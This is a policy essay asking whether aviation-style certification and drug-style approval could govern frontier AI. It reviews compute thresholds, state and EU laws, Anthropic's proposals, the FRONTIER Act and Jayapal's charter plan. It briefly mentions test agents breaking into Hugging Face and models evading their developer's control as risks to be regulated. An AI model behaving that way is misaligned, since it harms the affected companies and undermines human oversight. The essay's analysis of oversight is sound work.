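# Can Regulatory Models from Aviation and Biotechnology Contain Powerful AI Systems?

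## The question and the rules that govern frontier AI today

In 2026 the heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems asked governments to regulate them, and some cited existing regimes as models. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and proposed rules modeled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. By mid-July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also published plans. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this as the first time all three had put the same diagnosis, and similar remedies, in writing. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made a similar comparison in September, saying that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry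 can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*.

The other precedents come from biology. When calls for a slowdown grew in the autumn, Fountain's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026) revisited the Asilomar conference, where biologists worked out how to pause their genetic experiments until they had safety practices in place. At the end of November, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, went further. He said in an interview that developers should not build systems they cannot align, meaning systems they cannot make act in people's interests (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). This rule is closer to how most countries treat human cloning than to anything in aviation.

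These regimes differ in who decides and when. Under certification, a company may build what it likes, but a regulator then decides from test evidence whether to allow its release to the public. The certificate gives little assurance if the tests reveal little about how the system will behave. A prohibition doesn't depend on such tests, but it requires everyone capable of building the system to refrain. Another dispute is over who gains from the rules. On 2 December David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's latest plan regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. He argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on small developers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of reporting by Axios.

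### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the field advances, and that is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a stand-in. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is measured in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. California's main AI safety law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations.

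A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For the usual kind of language model, the computation is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) uses this approximation. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust that parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and well below the Californian one.

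A threshold based on training computation lets a company know early whether the rule will apply to it, but computation is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods can give a smaller model the abilities of an older, larger one, and the training total leaves out the computation a model uses later, when it works on a problem. California combines the threshold with a test of company size, so its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

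### Three senses of containment

Containment means keeping a powerful AI system from causing large-scale harm, and people use the word for three different approaches. A developer can confine a system while building and testing it, for instance by cutting off its internet access and guarding the file that holds its parameters. A company or government can control the system's release, or developers can decline to build it.

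Suleyman has done more than anyone to popularize the word "containment", and he has used it in different ways. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, Suleyman (2023) used it to mean an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms. He rejected the idea of sealing a technology in a box, except in extreme cases such as pathogens and rogue malware. In a January 2026 post, reported in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, he applied the word to the AI system itself. There, containment is the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce the limits, and it has to come before alignment. By November he was talking about stopping altogether. These positions are compatible, but they call for different institutions.

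Laboratory safety rules govern confinement during development, whether or not the work leads to a product. In the United States, biologists work at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on that system, as Fortune (2025) noted when the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3. It was the first Anthropic model to need more than level 2.

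Aircraft certification controls release. A regulator approves a design after the maker shows that it meets a fixed list of safety requirements, and until then the maker cannot sell it for ordinary use. This arrangement assumes that most of the danger comes after approval. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, not serving a customer. Rules that required models to be examined only at release would not have covered that test.

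Scientists and governments have put human reproductive cloning off limits instead of trying to make it safe enough to sell. The equivalent for AI would be not building powerful systems. A bill in Congress to ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) follows the same logic.

In 2023, Suleyman considered the comparison with cars, planes and medicines and found it insufficient. He argued that regulation is essential but does not stop determined bad actors or accidents, or address countries' strategic reasons for wanting the technology. He also argued that general-purpose technologies are harder to contain than specific ones, that software is harder to contain than hardware, and that technologies are harder to refuse when they give a country a large military or economic lead. AI is hard to contain on all these counts. However, he noted that it depends on scarce chips, which helps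 containment at least in the near term.

### From state certification to voluntary norms

The regimes differ in who examines the product and who can refuse it. Under state certification, a public agency does both. Amodei's plan allows for this, but also for what he calls "regulatory markets", in which the government authorises and inspects private organisations that evaluate the models. This is a form of delegation, in which a regulator authorises a private body, or a company's own staff, to decide on its behalf whether a product complies with the rules. The government could still block a release under either version.

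Under audited self-regulation, the industry writes the rules or pays for the body that does, and an outsider checks whether companies follow them. Hassabis's proposal of 14 July sits between this and delegation. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), industry would fund a "Frontier AI Standards Body", the federal government would oversee it, and the body would test models before release. Reviews would be voluntary at first but could become binding, which might move the body from near one end of the regulatory range to near the other.

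Nobody outside a company enforces purely voluntary norms. Microsoft published a voluntary code of conduct on 14 September, with a chain of command and a set of constraints for its models (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump later that month is also voluntary, although it provides for outside auditors. The leading companies disagree mainly about where on this range to settle. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei agree on the diagnosis but differ on how much power Washington should hold.

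Self-regulation means rules that a profession or an industry writes and enforces on itself, with or without state backing. Professions and industries have different reasons to keep their own rules.

Scientists can sometimes simply agree to leave something alone. In December 2024 a group of them called in the journal *Science* for nobody to create mirror life, meaning organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones and which immune systems might therefore fail to recognise. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had herself held a large grant to work towards a mirror cell. In Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion column, the writer credits the success of this pause to five conditions:

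- The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- Investors had put no money into the dangerous part of the work.
- So few people worked on it that they could reach an agreement among themselves.
- No government was racing its rivals to build a mirror organism.
- The leading researchers were willing to give up their own projects.

The columnist suggests that all five conditions had to hold at once, though a single case, only two years old, cannot establish that. The list is still a fair guide to what changes when the actors are companies. A biologist who gives up a line of research loses some years of work but can usually turn to another. An AI company that gives up a capability may lose customers to a rival, and it answers to investors who paid for that capability. Fountain calls this a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. Companies also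 face a legal obstacle that academics mostly do not. Herrera notes that AI executives have said a coordinated slowdown would need the government's consent to avoid breaking antitrust law. Critics such as Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, argue that the remedy has to include some way of turning the companies' decisions towards the public interest.

### The law in early December 2026

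Most of the existing AI safety law obliges companies to disclose things. Very little of it lets an official refuse a release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American example of a law governing frontier AI. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official approves models before release or can block them.

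Two other California bills cover who would certify or audit AI. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that volunteered for certification would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. Neither bill gave an official the power to stop a release. Legislators amended both after they were introduced, so it is worth checking their current text and status with the legislature before relying on them.

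New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a note on the legal site Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, classes them as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He thinks transparency is no longer enough, so he wants the federal government to have the power to block releases.

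The EU goes further. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. A provider does not need the Commission's approval before release. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it has no routine inspection at which to decide whether to do so. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

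In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order at the start of June 2026 that encourages companies to share new models with government auditors a month before public release (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat* also describes the submissions as voluntary. A company can decline without breaking any rule, and the auditors cannot veto a release.

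Washington nevertheless used export controls to stop a release that same summer. After the White House flagged a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was, the controls forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The government also managed the launch of an OpenAI model. Executives who had backed Trump's promise to leave AI alone then began asking for a formal framework. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that they complained the improvised regime was worse than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The companies' requests for regulation look less selfless given this history, because a certification regime would constrain them, but they would also know in advance what they had to show and to whom.

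Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Democrats take control in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Several competing bills propose measures including mandatory audits, emergency powers to halt a model, and an outright ban on superintelligence. Some of the bills have support in both parties. But the White House remains Republican, so *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry.

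Lawmakers have not settled on the core ideas either, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December. Nor have they settled whether a federal law should preempt, or override, the state laws. A weak federal law that preempted SB 53 and its counterparts could leave the country with fewer binding rules than it has now. In its proposed framework, Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress enacts rules at least as rigorous as the framework's strongest measures. One of the leading House bills, the FRONTIER Act, is under revision, and Lau and colleagues relay a report that the new version would override only less strict state laws. They also think the states may move faster than Congress, since Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November.

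## The case for certifying AI models before release, as aircraft and drugs are

No law in force in the United States or the European Union requires AI developers to get official approval before releasing a model. Aircraft makers and drug companies do need such approval, under a system called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying this system to frontier AI, defines it as one in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The burden of proof is on the maker, so a product without enough evidence of safety stays off the market even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

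### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

The process begins when a maker such as Boeing applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which is the approval of an aircraft's design. The application date determines which version of the safety rules the design must meet. An application for a large airliner lasts five years, and a maker that needs longer has to accept newer rules.

The FAA and the manufacturer then settle the certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. Most of the list comes from standing rules for large aircraft, many of them specific enough to test. For example, the structure must withstand one and a half times the highest load expected in service for at least three seconds, and the manufacturer must show that a full cabin can empty in 90 seconds with half the exits out of use. If a design has an unusual feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes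 special conditions for it. The FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category, so its engineers can object to a danger the list does not cover.

For each item, the regulator and the company agree on a means of compliance, which is the kind of evidence that will count as proof, such as a calculation, laboratory test, inspection or flight test. They agree on this before they see the results, because afterwards the company has an incentive to argue that whatever evidence it has is enough.

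An aircraft's maker tests components and flies prototypes before FAA pilots take part in the official flight tests. The agency delegates many findings to the makers' own employees instead of having its staff check every result. This practice drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

If the design passes, the FAA issues the type certificate. The maker must also earn a production certificate by showing that its factory can build copies that match the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers. The FAA must also approve any significant changes to the design.

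The FAA keeps its authority after an aircraft enters service. When a defect is found, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify every aircraft of that type, and it can ground them all until the work is done. In early 2024 it grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX, and *Certified Safe* cites this as the kind of power an AI regulator would need.

The Boeing 787 shows how these steps work together. Its lithium-ion batteries were new to large airliners, so the FAA wrote special conditions for them in 2007. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries failed on two aircraft when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, a rate at least 200 times the estimate. The certification process had accepted a bad estimate, but the FAA was able to ground the American 787s before anyone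 died. They returned to service that spring with a redesigned battery inside a steel enclosure.

Advocates of certification usually point to aviation's safety record. *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Since then, in January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The collision had little to do with the airliner's certification, but it is a reminder that the earlier record also depended on air traffic control, pilot training and maintenance.

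### One failure in a billion flight hours

An aircraft has thousands of parts that can fail, and the FAA requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. Under Section 25.1309 of its regulations, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and, since a revision in 2024, must not result from any single failure. The FAA's advisory circular on the rule, which describes an accepted way of complying, gives the corresponding numerical probabilities. The last column of the table gives the matching grade of software.

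| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion (10⁻⁹) | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | C |
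| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so system failures caused about one accident per 10 million hours. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the system-failure rate among them gives one per billion flight hours for each.

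A fleet of 5,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year flies 15 million hours in total. One catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would cause 0.015 accidents a year, or about one every 67 years. A hundred such conditions would cause 1.5 accidents a year. In practice most conditions are well below the limit, but the list of them still has to be close to complete, because the limit does nothing about conditions that nobody has thought of.

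No maker could prove such a low rate by test flying. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens no more than once in a billion hours would take about three billion flight hours without one, or 200 years of flying for the fleet in the example. Engineers instead calculate the rate from how often components fail and how they are connected. Suppose an aircraft can land safely with either of two control systems, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit.

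The calculation is reliable only if the systems fail independently. In 1989 an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and its fragments disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems at once. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates would have given a probability close to zero. Engineers now look specifically for single events that could disable several systems, which they can do because they know how the aircraft is laid out.

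Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out. A program fails when its design contains a mistake, and the same inputs will trigger the same mistake every time, so a failure rate per hour means little. The FAA therefore accepts evidence about how carefully a company wrote and checked the program. The main standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into the five levels in the table, according to the worst outcome a failure could cause. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and Level D only 26.

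Many of the objectives concern traceability. The developer must link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and must account for any code that serves no requirement. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with three yes-or-no conditions has eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests can be enough.

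A frontier AI model would be hard to fit into DO-178C. Its behavior comes mainly from billions of parameters set during training, and no engineer can link an individual parameter to a requirement. A developer could apply the standard to the ordinary software around the model, but that would leave out the model itself, which is the part people are worried about.

### How the FDA approves a drug

Drug approval is the nearest counterpart in biotechnology, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained its powers after disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the antibiotic sulfanilamide after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required makers to submit evidence of safety, but it gave the FDA only 60 days to object, after which the maker could start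 selling. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mainly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required makers to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe. Congress also ended approval by default, so a maker now can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it.

A company first studies a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then tests it on people in three phases. In phase 1 the company looks for a safe dose, usually with a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2 it gives the drug to up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, which can involve thousands of patients, the company usually assigns them at random to receive either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. The FDA can stop a trial it considers too dangerous. After the trials, the company submits all the results, and a team of FDA experts spends six to ten months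 deciding whether to approve the drug.

Even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among a million users, that would be 1,000 cases. This is why makers must keep reporting adverse reactions after a drug goes on sale, and why some drugs are later withdrawn. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

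The FAA and the FDA rely on different kinds of knowledge. Engineers understand why an aircraft flies and how its parts fail, so a modest number of tests can confirm many calculations. The FDA can approve a drug largely on its trial results, even when no one is sure how the drug works. It approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still debate lithium's mechanism. The FDA also weighs harms against benefits, and may accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that it would refuse in a headache pill.

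AI models resemble drugs more than aircraft in that developers can measure what a model does much better than they can explain it. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell discussed the drug comparison in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), whose subtitle refers to both the "pitfalls" and the "plausibility" of approval regulation. One of the main difficulties, for which *Certified Safe* cites them, is that AI's risks are so new that a regulator would struggle to write a complete list of requirements.

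Drug approval is also slow. Amodei says drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants faster routes for medicines developed with AI. He therefore favors stricter rules for AI models and, in some cases, lighter rules for the drugs they help design.

### What certification would involve for an AI model

*Certified Safe* closely adapts the FAA's process for certifying aircraft to AI models. A hypothetical "Federal AI Administration" would have to approve each stage before the next could begin. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its application would describe the model's design, training data, safety measures and data center security. The developer would also predict, with a margin of error, what the model would be able to do at set points during training. If it underestimated the model's abilities, it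 could face closer scrutiny or a pause in training.

During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up the certification basis together. The regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan a set of experiments to test whether the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating where the developer could offer it and with what safeguards. The regulator could later order a recall.

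Permission to train has only a loose parallel in aviation, where a prototype needs an experimental certificate before it can fly. *Certified Safe* adds this requirement mainly because a trained model is a computer file that someone could steal before release. The requirement would also let a regulator supervise the testing stage, when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

The plan's argument for approval regulation starts from incentives. Developers collect most of the rewards from a successful model, while a serious failure would harm the wider public. Competition also rewards the company that releases first. Developers know much more about their models than officials do and have little reason to share what they know. If they need a regulator's approval to release a model, they have to disclose the evidence that the regulator requires.

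Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so a regulator would receive few applications and could study each one closely. Developers already work in stages (design, training, testing, release, monitoring), which gives the regulator natural points to step in. When a single failure could do enormous damage, it is reasonable to ask for proof of safety in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

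These arguments make a good case for giving someone the power to block a model's release, but they are less convincing on whether the certification process would show when to use it. Two of the five main challenges in *Certified Safe* are writing a specific and complete list of requirements and designing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. The FAA's process also assumes that the design stays fixed after approval, whereas AI developers change their models and the surrounding software all the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

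### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei did not always favor binding rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law could have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious AI's cybersecurity risks had become, settled the matter. His June essay calls for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas:

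- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could speed up the other three

If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would confine this power to the four areas and add protections against political favoritism. He also thinks stricter measures may become necessary if AI systems come to look less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon.

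Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, turns these ideas into a proposal for legislators. It would cover companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test their own models, publish a report on their overall risks at least every six months, and give an outside evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. To keep companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

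In this framework the evaluator reviews the company's work, but the company doesn't need the evaluator's permission to release a model. A government agency could act in four situations: the company had not completed its reports or evaluation, the evaluator was not independent or qualified, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. One option in the framework would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. The FAA has no such restriction, and its power to make its own findings is a large part of why it counts as a certifier.

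By October Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, which a company spokesperson said expressed the June framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Automated research, the fourth area in Amodei's essay, is not among these grounds. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

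To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other department or official could suspend one at all. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this clause. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic's two models went offline on 12 June in that summer's export-control episode, and that customers got them back on 1 July. The draft appears to rule out a repeat without a court order. That would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, a reasonable aim after June. It also means that the government would have to prove a model is dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker has to prove its aircraft is safe.

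The threshold is high. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the incidents the leading developers have disclosed caused damage or deaths on that scale. A judge could still act on a foreseeable risk before any harm occurred, but someone would have to persuade the judge that the risk was imminent, using tests whose reliability is disputed.

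The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. That fits Anthropic's earlier position on preemption only if the draft is at least as strong as the June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, the day after the White House's executive order (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

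### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The sponsors have been revising the bill since, so the details here come from the July version.

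The bill sorts developers into tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or at release. Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million, must also write a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. The strictest duties apply to companies that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period.

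These very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would have access to records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months on whether the company was adequately controlling its catastrophic risks. The company would have 14 days to describe how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to state whether the corrections were enough. If the verifier concluded that a model had changed or shown new abilities in a way that undermined an earlier finding, it would have to report that within seven days. This partly addresses the problem of audits going out of date. The duties would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

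The verifier does not approve releases, however, so a company could release a model between two reports without asking anyone. The government's main power would instead be to issue emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

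This is the bill's equivalent of grounding a fleet. It is closer to the FAA's power than Anthropic's draft is, because the Secretary can act without first going to a judge. *Certified Safe* argues that any regulator that can force a recall also effectively controls releases, making it "an approval regulator in all but name". That overstates the Secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act, because an order would require evidence of imminent danger and would lapse unless the government kept proving its case. A company could release a poorly tested model that nobody had shown to be dangerous, whereas an aircraft maker could not release a poorly tested aircraft.

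The safety test in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the FDA's more than the FAA's. It requires a company to reduce risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. It sets no maximum probability for any kind of harm. The FDA can weigh benefits against risks because a drug treats a particular disease and trials measure how well it does so. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its developer could claim very large benefits to justify a considerable risk.

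The bill lets the Commerce Department raise its compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, those models will fall outside the law. Anthropic's framework notes this possibility and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually be better.

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International.

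### Jayapal's charter framework

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposes the closest thing to a true approval regime. Her National AI Charter Act, released on 1 October, is a framework, not yet a bill. Companies would have to show that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government testing facilities and obtain federal approval before releasing them. They would also have to build in emergency shutdown controls that federal inspectors could trigger.

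Rep. Pramila Jayapal's plan is modeled mainly on banking. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a charter to operate and have to renew it every ten years. Congress would decide whether to charter companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would handle the rest. Executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan, arguing that AI companies should have to accept conditions set by the public before they can operate, as banks, drug companies and nuclear plants already do.

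Jayapal wants both a bank-style license for the company and a type certificate for the product. Licensing the company as well has some logic, since a careless company can cause harm with a model that it never releases. But the framework also bars AI companies from owning businesses in retail, banking and pharmaceuticals, and it restricts the use of copyrighted works and personal data. A member of Congress could favor testing models before release and reject the rest. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a license. Experience in the states suggests that the framework would be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had stalled, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law.

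### The missing certification basis

The table compares the three proposals with the steps of aircraft certification. The Anthropic column combines the company's June framework with press accounts of the October draft.

| Step in aviation | Anthropic | FRONTIER Act, July version | Jayapal's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application for approval | None; duties depend on compute and company size | None; duties depend on compute and company size | Charter for the company; approval for high-risk systems |
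| Certification basis | None; broad areas of risk | None; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | None so far |
| Agreed means of compliance | Companies and evaluators choose their methods | Each verifier proposes methods when it applies for a license | None so far |
| Tests | By the company, with an outside review | By the company, with an outside review | In government facilities |
| Approval before release | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems |
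| Checks on the product in use | Regular reports and reviews | Continuing review by the verifier | Tests by officials and certified nonprofits |
| Grounding | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Commerce Department, for 45 or 90 days at a time | Federal inspectors, by direct order |

The production and airworthiness certificates have no exact equivalent for AI models, because copying a file does not introduce defects as building an aircraft can. The closest thing would be a check that the model customers use, with its safeguards switched on, is the one the evaluators examined.

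The more serious gap is that no proposal contains a certification basis, meaning a list of specific things a model must be shown to do, or not do, before release. An aviation-style requirement might be that people with no training in biology, given the model for a week, do no better on a set planning task than people with a search engine. With such a list, a company would know what to aim for and an official would have a clear reason to refuse a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, two verifiers could use different benchmarks, both approved by the Commerce Department, and reach different conclusions about similar models. Jayapal's framework would give the government the strongest power to refuse a release, but it does not yet state the grounds for refusal.

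Outside experts cannot easily fill this gap with their own judgment. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let private bodies take over more of the work only as they show they can do it well. The government would always keep the power to act when they fail.

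Amodei deliberately leaves out a fixed list of requirements. If a law set rigid requirements for future models, items that turn out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He says Anthropic has seen this problem in its own safety policy. Revising a law is much harder for Congress than revising a policy is for a company.

This is a good reason to keep the list out of the statute, but a weaker reason to have no list, because an agency can write it instead. In aviation, Congress gave the FAA its authority, and the FAA writes the detailed requirements and can add special conditions for a single design. The FRONTIER Act would allow something similar on a small scale, giving the Commerce Department 180 days to issue minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and requiring it to review them every year. However, those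 requirements would apply to a company's procedures, so a company could meet all of them without showing that any particular model was safe.

American officials began certifying aircraft before they had a complete list of requirements. They issued the first type certificate in 1927, to a small biplane, and the one-in-a-billion figure came decades later. An AI regulator could likewise start with the few requirements that experts agree on and add more over time. However, much of aviation's list came from investigating crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study.

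## The case for copying how aviation learns from accidents

Aviation's safety rules continue after certification, with a system for learning from failures. Regulators could copy this system for AI without first agreeing on what a safe model is, because investigators can find out what went wrong even if nobody had written a rule against it.

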